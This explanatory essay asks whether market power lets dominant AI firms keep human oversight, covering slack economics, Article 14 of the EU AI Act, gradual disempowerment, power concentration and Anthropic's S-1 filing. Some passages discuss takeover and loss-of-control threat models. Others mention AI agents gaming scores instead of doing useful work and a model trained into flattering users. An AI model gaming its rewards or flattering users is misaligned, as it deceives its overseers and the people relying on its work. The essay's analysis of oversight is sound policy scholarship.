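# Human oversight of AI kept by a few dominant firms: human influence or control by a narrow elite?

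## Why might dominant firms keep humans in control of AI?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people monitor an AI system and have both the authority and the practical ability to correct or stop it. Companies now give AI systems work that employees used to do, such as writing software, answering customers and screening job applicants, and they choose how closely a person watches each task. In the strictest arrangement, which engineers call a human in the loop, a person must approve, or can block, the system's decisions. In the loosest, the system acts alone and somebody may read a summary afterwards.

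The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what people overseeing AI systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk should be able to do. They should be able to interpret the output correctly, disregard, override or reverse it, and safely halt the system with a "stop" button or something similar. They must also stay alert to automation bias, the habit of trusting an answer because a machine produced it. These requirements don't bind anyone yet. They take effect on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU safety laws already cover. For most uses, firms still decide for themselves how much oversight to pay for.

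### What oversight costs

Wages are the obvious part of the bill, but delay can matter more. The economists Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, write the cost of checking a piece of AI work as

c = w × t / S

where w is the wage of the expert who checks it, t is the time that passes before a mistake would show, and S is the expert's stock of experience. A coding error can show within milliseconds, when the program fails to compile. A bad venture-capital investment can take years to reveal itself, and for all that time somebody carries the liability for an error that nobody has found. Experience shortens the wait, since an expert can often foresee how a decision will turn out, but experts charge for it. If a checker with twice the experience costs three times as much, the check becomes half as expensive again.

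The firm then compares this cost with what the assurance is worth to it. Catalini and colleagues expect a firm to deploy an AI system unchecked when the system does a task for less than a human wage but a proper check costs more than the firm is willing to spend. They expect such tasks to multiply, because more computing power makes AI work cheaper while checking still takes human time. They also argue that today's checkers are hard to replace, because a firm that automates junior work stops training the people who would have become its experts. The formula is a modelling choice, not a measurement of any actual firm, but it explains why people still check a chatbot's short answer and may not check a year-long project.

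Lost sales are the remaining cost. A developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on AI risks published in February 2026. Stronger safeguards can also make a product worse or more expensive to run. For instance, filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs use extra computing power.

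### The competitive-pressure claim

In January 2025 the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit and his colleagues argued that a company that insists on strict human oversight will be slower and more expensive than a rival that lets AI decide, and will become uncompetitive. They were writing about gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states as AI replaces human participation, without any sudden takeover. In the version for the ICML machine-learning conference, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, they argue that decision-makers at every level, not only in companies, will face pressure to reduce human involvement, and that those who resist will eventually be replaced by those who do not.

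Kulveit and colleagues think that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions will not solve the problem, because it can arise even when every manager acts sensibly and every system does what its designers intended. They also don't count on governments to prevent it, since they expect the companies that replace people to use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion in favour of replacement.

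Their argument is about where incentives lead, and there was little direct evidence for it when they made it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the previous edition of the same survey, noted a lack of direct studies of safety spending in the AI market and turned to other industries. Early commercial airlines had thin margins because aircraft cost so much to buy and maintain, and they sometimes cut corners on safety procedures to keep fares competitive. But the same passage notes that a firm that releases a risky product can lose its users' trust, so its long-term interest may favour more safety spending than short-term sales would suggest.

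Two economic models from late 2026 add to the doubt. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies a supply chain in which one company provides a language model and several competing firms build products on it. Competition generally leads the product firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The model provider, however, may invest too little, because it does not receive the full value of its safety work.

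Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, considers a firm whose AI agent can spend computing capacity on useful work or on something that merely earns the agent a good score, such as passing a test without solving the underlying problem. The owner loses income when the agent pursues scores this way, and so has a selfish reason to pay for checks. Market prices also discourage this behavior. When agents across the economy neglect useful work, firms want fewer workers and wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining useful AI work more profitable, so an agent that gives some weight to its firm's profit has less reason to pursue scores instead.

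But straying also raises the risk of a loss that hits every firm at once, and each small owner treats that risk as fixed. In Pinter's model, a modest, coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verification can make people better off. Spending more on verification without changing capacity does not necessarily do so, because if every firm does it, wages rise, useful AI work becomes less profitable, and part of the gain disappears.

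The claim that competition destroys oversight therefore seems too broad. Firms have reason to keep checks that protect their own income or that customers notice and will pay for. The checks at risk are those that mostly protect other people or prevent harm that would appear long after the sale, and these may well include the most important ones.

### The shelter argument

If competition removes that kind of oversight, a firm that faces little competition might be able to keep it. This is the shelter argument, and the ideas it combines are much older than modern AI.

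A firm with market power can hold prices above cost without losing its customers to rivals, so it takes in more than it needs to survive. Economists use the word slack for the money and effort a firm can spend on things it does not need for survival. The simplest theory predicts no slack even in a monopoly, because the owners would want as much profit as possible, but in 1935 the British economist John Hicks gave a reason to expect some. *Competition, Monopoly, and the Pursuit of Money* (Alchian and Kessel, 1962) reproduces the passage. Hicks noted that profit often changes very little near its highest point. If a monopolist's sales fall in a straight line as its price rises, and its product costs nothing to make, setting the price 10 percent too high loses it only 1 percent of its profit. Hicks concluded that "the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life", because finding the exact best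 price takes trouble and he suspected that people in monopoly positions often dislike trouble.

Thirty years later the American economist Harvey Leibenstein argued in *Allocative Efficiency vs. "X-Efficiency"* (1966) that slack was large. He began with the usual estimates of what society loses through monopolies' high prices, which were tiny; one for the United States came to 0.07 percent of national product. He then looked inside firms. Advisers from the International Labour Organization had reorganised work in factories in countries including India, Burma and Israel, and had frequently cut unit costs by more than a quarter without new capital. Some firms drifted back to their old methods after the advisers left. In Egypt, one oil refinery had for years been nearly twice as productive per worker as another less than half a mile away, and the less productive one improved only under new management.

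Leibenstein called this kind of waste X-inefficiency because, according to The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics (2008), no existing term seemed broad enough to cover all its causes. He wrote that where competitive pressure is light, many people will put in less effort to have less pressure and better relations with colleagues, and costs will rise.

Leibenstein's evidence is stronger for the claim that firms waste resources than for the claim that sheltered firms waste more. Most of his cases compare a factory before and after some change, rather than a monopolist with a competitor, and he conceded that they might be untypical. *Retrospectives* (Perelman, 2011) recounts the heavy criticism, led by the economist George Stigler, of his article, which had attacked the basic assumption that firms minimise their costs. *Monopoly Slack and Competitive Rigor* (Farrell, 2001) later reached a similar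 result while still assuming that managers are rational. In its numerical example, a monopoly runs less efficiently because it cannot set its top managers against rivals in a contest, which makes it harder to get them to work. The example shows how monopoly slack could arise, but not how common it is.

### What shelter changes

Suppose one unit of an AI service costs 100 to produce without human review and 106 with it, and customers cannot tell which they are getting. In a competitive market, firms that skip review undercut each other until the price falls to 100. A firm that keeps its reviewers must also sell at 100, so it loses 6 on every unit and eventually closes. A firm with enough market power to sell at 130 earns 24 a unit with review and 30 without, so it survives whether or not it keeps its reviewers.

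So shelter from competition allows a firm to keep human oversight but does not require it. Dismissing the reviewers gains a firm 6 a unit in both markets. A firm that keeps them has to close in the competitive market, but only makes a smaller profit in the sheltered one. Whether the reviewers stay at the sheltered firm depends on whether somebody with authority there values keeping them more than the extra profit.

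Human review could also survive without monopoly. If customers could see the review and valued it at more than 6, a competing firm could charge for it. If the law required every firm to review, and regulators enforced it, the price would settle at 106 and no firm would lose business to a rival that skipped it. The argument that monopoly shelters human review matters most where neither condition holds.

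The quiet life supports this argument less than it first appears to. Hicks had in mind a monopolist who passes up a small gain, whereas the reviewers cost the sheltered firm 6 out of 30, a fifth of its profit. Leibenstein also includes controlling other people's activities among the burdens that people shed when pressure is light, and watching an AI system closely is a similar burden. An executive who wanted a quiet life might find it easiest to let the system run. The shelter argument therefore depends on executives who care enough about control to accept the cost and trouble of oversight, and market power alone does not give them that motivation.

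Alchian and Kessel point out that people can usually buy a monopoly. If a firm's present managers are content to earn 24 a unit, an investor who plans to dismiss the reviewers and earn 30 can offer more for the firm than it is worth under them. Free capital markets would then pass the monopoly to whoever can make the most profit from it, even if it has no competitors. On this view, a firm needs protection from its own investors as well as its rivals to keep its reviewers, and much depends on who can outvote or replace the people at the top.

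They also describe a case in which the objection loses its force. The cardinal sin of a monopolist, they write, is to be too profitable, because high profits invite the state to step in. They chiefly meant regulated utilities, but they thought a large unregulated firm such as General Motors would limit its profits in the same way. When a firm cannot safely keep extra profit, its managers give up very little by spending it on something else, such as a lavish office or, one might add, a department of human reviewers. Theory cannot settle what the leading AI firms actually do with their slack.

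Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, considers what happens if AI begins to speed up AI research, so that a lead of a few months grows into an overwhelming advantage. Police forces and armies might then have to rely on a single company's AI to protect them from that same AI. One remedy would be to keep several companies level with one another, but Cotra objects that "a tighter race means less slack to do alignment and control". Alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, and control means keeping those systems in check. The slack is probably time more than money. A developer with a six-month lead can spend two months on testing and still be ahead.

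Cotra does not advocate shelter, though. The same lead that would give a company time to be careful could also give it "an unprecedented amount of unaccountable power", which her essay aims to prevent. The sheltered firm in the invented example raises the same worry on a smaller scale. It has kept its reviewers, so people there can still correct the AI or stop it. But that choice was made by insiders, meaning the founders, executives, directors, trustees and senior staff who can decide what the firm's AI does. They can reverse it next year, and the firm will survive that too. The customers who pay 130 a unit had no part in the decision.

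## Is a human in the loop the same as human influence?

People at the sheltered firm can still stop its AI, but its customers have no say in what the AI does. This is possible because "human control" covers two separate questions: whether a person or an AI system makes a given decision, and how many people have a say in it. The second depends on who writes the rules, who can change them and who can remove the people in charge.

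Take an invented city that has to share out places at its popular schools. It could do so in four ways:

| | Many people have a say | Few people have a say |
|---|---|---|
| **A person decides** | Officials assign places under rules that an elected council passed. Parents can appeal, and can vote the council out. | A private operator runs the schools. Its staff assign places under rules that its two owners wrote. |
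| **An AI system decides** | An AI system assigns places. The elected council sets its priorities after public hearings and can replace it. | An AI system assigns places under the two owners' rules, and no staff check the results. |

Parents may prefer to deal with a person. A mother whose son has missed out might find a sympathetic official at the private operator and only get an automated letter from the council. But she and other parents can vote for a council that will change the rule, whereas the operator's two owners can ignore her for as long as they like.

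A sheltered firm with strong oversight belongs in the same box as the private operator with human staff, because people decide but few people have a say. If competition removes a firm's oversight, the firm moves down the table, from decisions by people to decisions by AI. Market power might prevent that, but it doesn't move the firm from the right-hand column to the left, where more people have a say.

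The few people in control can also lose it to the AI. The two owners might begin by instructing the AI system and, some years later, approve whatever it proposes because they no longer understand the schools well enough to object. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish power that a small group of humans gathers from power that passes to AI systems, and their warning about gradual disempowerment concerns the latter. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, uses "disempowerment" more broadly, to include a group of humans using AI systems to seize power and disempower everyone else. Oversight inside a firm protects against losing power to the AI, but it protects much less against the people who run the firm, since they give the overseers their orders.

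*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A person, a company, a government or humanity as a whole might have this ability, and one group can control a situation in which another has lost control. Control also has levels, so someone can lose it over small decisions and keep it over large ones. On this definition, the claim that humans are in control is incomplete unless it specifies which humans and what they control.

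### Whose reasons does the AI follow?

An influential philosophical account of human control came out of the debate over autonomous weapons. Many governments and campaigners agreed that "meaningful human control" over lethal force was essential, but nobody had worked out what the phrase meant. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to define it in a way designers could use. They first argue that having a person in the loop is not enough, because that person may only press a button whenever a light goes on, without the information or the options to do anything else.

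They propose two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, so that it would behave differently if those reasons were different. They illustrate this with an image classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies. It labelled the photographs correctly only because most of the wolves stood in snow, so it would have called a husky in snow a wolf. Similarly, a system may do what people want today without tracking their reasons, and carry on unchanged when those reasons change.

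Under the tracing condition, at least one person involved in designing or operating the system must understand what it can do and appreciate their own moral responsibility for its effects. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, discusses the 2018 crash in which a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. He argues that simply declaring the safety driver or a software engineer responsible would not have met this condition, because that person would also have needed suitable training and a practical way to act on the responsibility.

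These conditions are demanding, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not say whose reasons the system must track, only that the reasons must be human. A system need not follow its operator's reasons if it sufficiently follows the relevant reasons of others along the chain, such as designers, programmers, legislators or policy-makers. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also regard meaningful human control as necessary but not sufficient for a good system, so a system under such control can still serve bad goals.

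The tracking idea suggests a test of whether a group has influence over a firm's AI: would the AI act differently if the group changed its mind? If the founders of the sheltered firm decided that its AI should turn away a certain kind of customer, the AI would do so. If the customers thought this unfair, nothing would change unless the insiders chose to listen, so the AI tracks the insiders' reasons. Tracing needs only one person with the right understanding, and that person can be an insider. A firm that answers to nobody outside could therefore meet both conditions.

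One could reply that the tracking condition refers to *relevant* reasons, and that the reasons of the people a system affects are always relevant, so the sheltered firm fails the condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave room for this reply. They accept that people who agree on the condition may disagree about whether a system meets it, because they disagree about which norms the system should follow. Kozlovski regards deciding whose reasons a system should track, and what to do when they conflict, as a primary challenge in meeting the condition. The theory shows that someone must make this choice, but it does not settle whose reasons count.

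### Who appoints the overseers under Article 14?

European law is more definite about who oversees. The European Commission's text of Article 14 refers to "natural persons to whom human oversight is assigned". The deployer, the organisation that uses the AI system, makes the assignment. Article 26, as reproduced in law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, requires the deployer to choose people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but leaves it free to organise its own resources. The provider, which supplies the system, must build in oversight measures or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. When an employer buys a hiring system from a software company, those two firms arrange the oversight, and the job applicants do not choose the overseers.

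Applicants cannot rely on even this much until December 2027, because an amending regulation postponed the duties from August 2026, according to the National Law Review.

The strictest provision in Article 14 covers systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before the deployer acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for police and border work. The text does not require either person to come from outside the deployer.

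Article 14 does, however, give human oversight an aim beyond the firm's own interest, which is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The European Parliament and national governments settled on that aim. If a firm complied in earnest, its AI system would track some of the legislators' reasons as well as the firm's own. But the aim covers harms, not the purpose of the system. An employer whose hiring system respects every applicant's rights can still use it to pursue any hiring policy it likes.

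There is also a risk that a human overseer makes a bad system look acceptable. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) quotes Green (2022), who studied rules requiring people to oversee government algorithms. Green argues that people cannot perform the oversight these rules demand, so the rules legitimise faulty tools. Green proposes "institutional oversight" as the central safeguard instead. *AI and Human Oversight* itself concludes that organisations may praise human intervention while leaving people little room to override the AI.

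### Society in the loop

Rahwan (2017), in *Society-in-the-Loop*, explains why putting an expert in the loop works in some cases and not in others. A pilot who supervises an autopilot shares the goal of everyone on board, which is to land safely. But when a company programs millions of self-driving cars, software that puts too much weight on protecting passengers, who own the cars or pay to ride in them, may increase the danger to pedestrians. An engineer can estimate the size of each risk, but engineering knowledge does not show how much danger to one group is acceptable to make the other safer.

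Rahwan holds that in such cases society has to agree on how to trade off competing values and on which groups get the benefits and bear the costs. He sums up the proposal as society-in-the-loop = human-in-the-loop + social contract. He models it on the relationship between citizens and a government, in which citizens do not take part in the details of governing but can replace the people who do. He applies this to algorithms that rule over important parts of people's lives "whether or not they are actually operated by governments", which would include those of a dominant firm.

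He and his co-authors also built a public survey that asked people what self-driving cars should do in moral dilemmas, and by 2017 it had collected over 30 million decisions. So it is possible to ask the public about an AI system's values on a very large scale. But a carmaker can ignore the results. Citizens have influence over a government because they can replace its decision-makers, and neither a survey nor a firm's decision to keep human reviewers gives them that power over a company. There, it depends mostly on votes and board seats, which customers usually do not have.

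### Twice the reviewers, a fraction of the rule-writers

The people who write an AI system's rules matter more as the system takes on longer tasks. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) consider AI agents, which plan and carry out many steps on their own. Approving every step would defeat the purpose of using an agent, and looking only at the overall pattern of its work is too coarse, because some harms show up only after the fact. They conclude that people must do much of the overseeing in advance, by writing a "normative agenda" that sets out what the agent should pursue, what it may and may not do, which values it should weigh in unclear cases, and when it must hand a decision back to a person.

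Their running example is an AI secretary that handles a research-group leader's correspondence. It turns down meeting requests, each for a sensible reason, such as the slot already being taken. But over a week, the refusals fall mostly on students, who tend to ask at short notice. The leader cares about supervising her students and would object if she saw the pattern. A reviewer who checked the refusals one at a time would find nothing wrong.

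Suppose a health insurer uses AI to decide 10 million claims a year. Its 500 human reviewers each check 2,000 randomly chosen claims a year. A panel of 200 people writes the rules for paying claims and changes them by majority vote. The panel includes doctors, lawyers, regional managers and representatives elected by policyholders. The insurer then doubles the number of reviewers and hands control of the rules to a committee of seven executives. Both before and after these changes, the AI misapplies the rules in 5 percent of claims, and reviewers correct every mistake they see.

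| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 500 | 1,000 |
| Share of claims that a person checks | 10% | 20% |
| Share of claims with an uncorrected mistake | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| People who write the rules | 200 | 7 |
| Votes that can change a rule | 101 | 4 |

The insurer has doubled human control if that means people checking the AI's decisions, so it could truthfully advertise that it had doubled its human oversight. But people now have far less say in what the AI decides.

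The extra reviewers correct 50,000 more mistakes a year, many of which would have cost sick people money. But they judge mistakes by the written rules. Suppose four of the seven executives vote to reject every claim that arrives more than 30 days after treatment. A patient who files on day 31 is now twice as likely to have a person look at her claim, but that person will reject it. If the AI pays a late claim by accident, a reviewer who spots the payment will reverse it. The extra review therefore means that the four executives' decision is applied more consistently.

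Political scientists have long distinguished these two kinds of power, and *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) summarises the main accounts. Robert Dahl defined power in 1957 as getting somebody to do what they would not otherwise do. In 1962 Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz added control of the agenda, which means preventing some options from being considered. The insurer's reviewers have power over individual claims in Dahl's sense, since they can overrule the AI, but they are never asked whether the 30-day rule should exist.

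But counting rule-writers is a crude measure. If the chief executive had picked all 200 members of the old panel and could dismiss any of them, the panel might have been no more independent than the seven. Seven people elected by the policyholders could represent them better than 200 appointees. The loss in the example comes partly from having fewer rule-writers and partly from removing everyone who answered to the policyholders.

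Baum and colleagues want other reasonable parties to be able to challenge a normative agenda, because careful people acting in good faith would write different ones. They also want the people a system affects to contribute when its owner inspects the results. The research-group leader in their example writes rules mainly for her own correspondence, but the case for letting others challenge the rules is much stronger when seven people write them for millions of policyholders who had no part in choosing them.

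### When few hands become an extreme concentration

In the sociologist Max Weber's classic definition, power is the probability that one actor in a social relationship can "carry out his own will despite resistance". Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, adapt it to mean an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, including over the resistance of others. Resistance matters in both versions because power is hard to see without it. Outsiders can't tell whether the insurer's executives or its policyholders are in charge until the two groups want different rules.

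Stead and Hobbs call AI-driven power concentration *extreme* only when it meets three conditions. AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire the power. They must use it to severely disempower a majority of people. The result must also become entrenched in a self-reinforcing order that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse.

A dominant firm run by a small group does not meet this definition just by being dominant. The insurer's customers are not a majority of the population, let alone of humanity, and a legislature could still ban the 30-day rule. Small groups have always run large companies, so the worry is about what AI could add. One mechanism that Stead and Hobbs list, unitary leadership, bears directly on human oversight. Company leaders have so far depended on boards and senior executives, just as heads of state have depended on generals and officials who could turn against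 them. Loyal AI systems could let a leader do without these people.

Human reviewers might make this harder, since a leader who needs a thousand people to carry out a policy has to worry that some will refuse. But this check works only if the reviewers can refuse without being replaced by the AI they review. The insurer's reviewers are in a weak position to refuse, because their job is to apply the seven executives' rules.

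### Three readings of "preserving human influence"

People who say that dominant firms could preserve human influence may mean any of three things. The least demanding is that some human decides. The sheltered firm fully meets this standard for as long as its insiders keep the reviewers, whether it has one insider or seven. The standard has some value because it rules out a future in which AI systems pursue goals that no person chose and no person can stop, but a dictator with obedient AI systems would also meet it.

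On a more demanding reading, human influence requires that people in general keep a share of influence. The present is an imperfect baseline. Hadshar notes in *Extreme power concentration* that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, but that over two billion live in electoral democracies and no company earns even 1 percent of world GDP. Keeping human reviewers adds little to the public's share, though it gives the reviewers jobs and perhaps some discretion over individual cases. Market power may even reduce that share, since customers who dislike a dominant firm's rules have few rivals to turn to. The public can still gain influence over such a firm through law, as with the aims of Article 14, but that influence comes from legislatures and regulators and would apply to a competitive firm too.

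The remaining reading is that people can still contest and reverse decisions. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) define permanent human disempowerment as humanity losing both its influence over the long-term course of civilisation and any realistic way of regaining it. This could happen even if people survived and prospered. They argue that handing decisions to AI is not enough to cause permanent disempowerment, because people may keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing the AI, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

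The sheltered firm partly qualifies on this reading. If a court ordered the insurer to pay its late claims, the insurer would have staff who understood the system, could find the rejected claims and could change how the AI treated new ones. A firm that had dismissed its reviewers years earlier might be unable to obey the order. Oversight therefore keeps reversal possible in practice, which is the best argument that the sheltered firm protects more than its insiders' interests. But neither the reviewers nor the policyholders can start a reversal themselves. Unless a court, a regulator or a legislature steps in, the 30-day rule stands until four of the seven executives vote to drop it.

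## Do leading AI firms have slack, and what do firms spend it on?

The firm that sells at 130 and can afford its reviewers is hypothetical. Real AI companies may not have that protection from competition, and a company that does may spend the extra money on something other than human oversight. Lawyers and economists have argued for several years about whether AI companies will gain market power. Older research, mostly on American banks and manufacturers, examines what managers did when a law protected their firm from rivals or investors.

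### The natural-monopoly case

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, explain the idea with ping-pong balls. Suppose one factory could make all the balls the world wants. A second factory would be a waste. If someone built it anyway, the two owners would undercut each other until the price fell to the cost of making one more ball, and neither would earn back the cost of building its factory.

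AI companies have a similar cost structure, because training a model is expensive and answering a question with it is cheap. The legal scholar Tejas Narechania built on this in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022). Suppose training costs $1 billion and each answer costs another tenth of a cent. A firm that answers a trillion questions spends 0.2 cents on each. If two firms each train a model and split those questions evenly, both spend 0.3 cents per answer, so a single firm answering all of them could undercut either one.

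Narechania also argued that a popular product collects more data from its users, the company trains a better model on that data, and the better model attracts still more users. He and Ganesh Sitaraman developed the case in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), and wanted the government to act before a monopoly formed. The economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra were more cautious in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2025), describing fierce competition among the leading developers but also economies of scale that could concentrate the market later.

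Only a handful of companies build the most capable models. Goldstein and Salib count OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google DeepMind and perhaps Elon Musk's xAI.

### Fast followers

Goldstein and Salib accept that training a model is expensive and answering a question is cheap, but they think the training bill should be compared with the size of the market. By some guesses, GPT-5 cost OpenAI about $1 billion to train. The company probably spends several times that on answering users' questions, and it expected more than $13 billion of revenue in 2025. A market of that size can cover several firms' training bills.

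Training costs also fall quickly. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that these costs halve every eight months, so a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $125 million in two years. Extra spending brings diminishing returns, because doubling a model's performance takes several orders of magnitude more computing power. A rival that spends far less therefore ends up only somewhat behind. OpenAI spent over $100 million on GPT-4, the best model of 2023. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained a much better model for just over $5 million. Neither figure includes the research that made the training possible, but Goldstein and Salib point out that anyone can now repeat DeepSeek's run for roughly the same money.

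They also think that user data has lost most of its importance. Developers now improve their models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever reasoning led to a correct answer. This requires good problems and virtual environments that can check the answers, which engineers can build without any users. Too much training on what users like can even do harm, as it did in 2025 when it made one of OpenAI's models so flattering that it became less useful.

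The industry's history supports them so far. Two start-ups, OpenAI and Anthropic, overtook Google, which had looked like the obvious future monopolist in 2017. Google had invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and had plenty of money and computers.

Goldstein and Salib estimate that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lag the leading models by about six months. A lead of that length is still worth a great deal. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, although customers could have downloaded a model nearly as good. Some of them probably pay for reliability or out of habit, as well as for the newest model. Goldstein and Salib note that some people prefer Claude's manner to ChatGPT's, and they count such differences as a barrier to monopoly. But this loyalty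 also gives each firm mild market power, because it can charge a little more than its rivals.

The weakest part of the fast-follower argument is its assumption that followers will keep catching up. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI has been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI. If he is right, the company with the best model may also have the best AI help in building the next one, so its lead could grow. Followers also need chips, and Amodei wants the United States to maintain its export controls, which make chips harder to get in China, where DeepSeek and some other followers are based.

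### Power without profit

Goldstein and Salib also describe a future in which AI companies are immensely powerful despite having no market power. In their scenario, the world economy grows by 10 percent a year, from $110 trillion today to $672 trillion in 2045. By then, four AI companies have automated about 6 percent of it, and each takes in $10 trillion a year, about fifteen times the current revenue of Walmart or Amazon. Competition holds their profits to 1 percent of revenue, about what an American grocery store makes. Each company therefore makes $100 billion in profit, which is a lot by today's standards but only 0.015 percent of the 2045 world economy.

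They offer this as one plausible outcome among many, and point out that most of the gains would go to people other than the AI companies' shareholders. But this outcome would count against the shelter argument. The companies would do a large share of the world's work, so a mistake or a bad rule inside one of them could affect billions of people, yet they would have almost nothing to spend on oversight that customers do not pay for.

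Suppose that extra human review adds 6 percent to a company's costs, as it did for the invented firm, and that the company cannot raise its prices to pay for it. For every $100 of revenue, the profits would be:

| Company | Profit now | Profit with the extra review |
|---|---|---|
| Invented sheltered firm | $23.10 | $18.50 |
| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | $8.40 | $2.90 |
| Goldstein and Salib's AI company of 2045 | $1.00 | a loss of $4.90 |

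The 6 percent is only an illustration, and Anthropic's costs already include whatever checking it does. Still, a margin like Anthropic's could cover a modest amount of extra review, but not a large amount.

### A rich company with little to spare

The Anthropic figures come originally from its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October 2026 before its public share offering. According to *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), a summary of the filing by the Chinese business site Huxiu, Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million on revenue of $11.6 billion in the second quarter, its first quarterly operating profit. It still made an operating loss of $693 million over the first half of the year.

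A company can have market power and still report a thin profit margin. Anthropic spent 48 percent of its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, and part of that presumably went toward developing future models. A company that stopped developing new models could report a much larger profit until its competitors caught up.

Anthropic also has $131.65 billion in cash, according to Huxiu, and Mowshowitz notes that it has spent very little of the $141 billion it has raised. At six percent of second-quarter costs, the extra review would cost about $635 million a quarter, so at that scale the cash would pay for it for about fifty years.

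Anthropic has much less slack than its bank balance suggests if it must meet its spending commitments to stay in business. It has promised to spend several times its cash on computing power. Huxiu counts more than $530 billion over the next eight to ten years, including about $114.5 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, while Mowshowitz puts the total at roughly $800 billion. Some agreements require minimum payments whatever the demand, although customers can cut their use fairly quickly (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). The company also expects its revenue growth to slow (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq listing and says revenue growth will slow*).

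Some of the AI industry's protection from competition may lie with its suppliers. Goldstein and Salib leave chips and cloud computing out of their analysis, but they agree that those markets look much more concentrated than the market for models. The suppliers may therefore collect much of the money that the model companies cannot keep. Google sells computing power to Anthropic and also competes with it. Google's very profitable search business could pay for a lot of oversight of its own models even if they made no money, but Google does not oversee Anthropic's models.

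Money cannot solve every problem of oversight either. Anthropic warns investors that its models' autonomous work could outpace its human reviewers, according to Mills. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's statement that its models write a large and growing share of its code and "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". Anthropic's revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million in September 2025 to over $6.6 million a year later. Revenue is a poor measure of how much work the models do, but the rise suggests that the company now has far fewer employees for each unit of AI work, even though it has more than $130 billion in the bank.

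### Would a leader slow down alone?

A company can also use a lead to test a model for longer before releasing it. Anthropic behaves as if it has little time to spare. Mills reports that the company tells investors in a filing that its success depends in large part on having the best frontier models, and admits that the models' abilities may advance faster than its safety measures. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic will not slow down on its own. He also says the company claims there that it will lose to its rivals unless AI takes over much of its AI research.

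The company had taken a similar position in June. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote in a report that the company would pause only if its competitors at the frontier verifiably did so too, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*.

In September, Amodei made a similar distinction between what a company can do alone and what requires coordination. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with employee-like access, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that governments seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic adopted the evaluators on its own. The limits, he wrote, would need the whole industry, and some forms of coordination would need government support because they are legally difficult. A few evaluators cost little, but a slower pace could lose the company its lead.

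In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission, and that it would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He is a chief executive describing his own company, so he has a strong incentive to say this. But if his statements are true, Anthropic has had some slack and has spent part of it on purposes other than profit.

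A prospectus is also hard to interpret, because lawyers list every conceivable risk to protect the company from lawsuits, while the company wants to look like a good investment. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he is right, Anthropic may be more willing to slow down than the filing implies.

The usual argument against a company pausing alone is that a less careful company would take the lead. The LessWrong essay *what if anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* objects that this ignores how others might respond. After Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, the head of Germany's federal cybersecurity agency called for a German AI safety institute, which the writer had not expected. A pause by the leading company might alarm governments in the same way, but one official's call for a new institute is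 weak evidence that rival companies would slow down.

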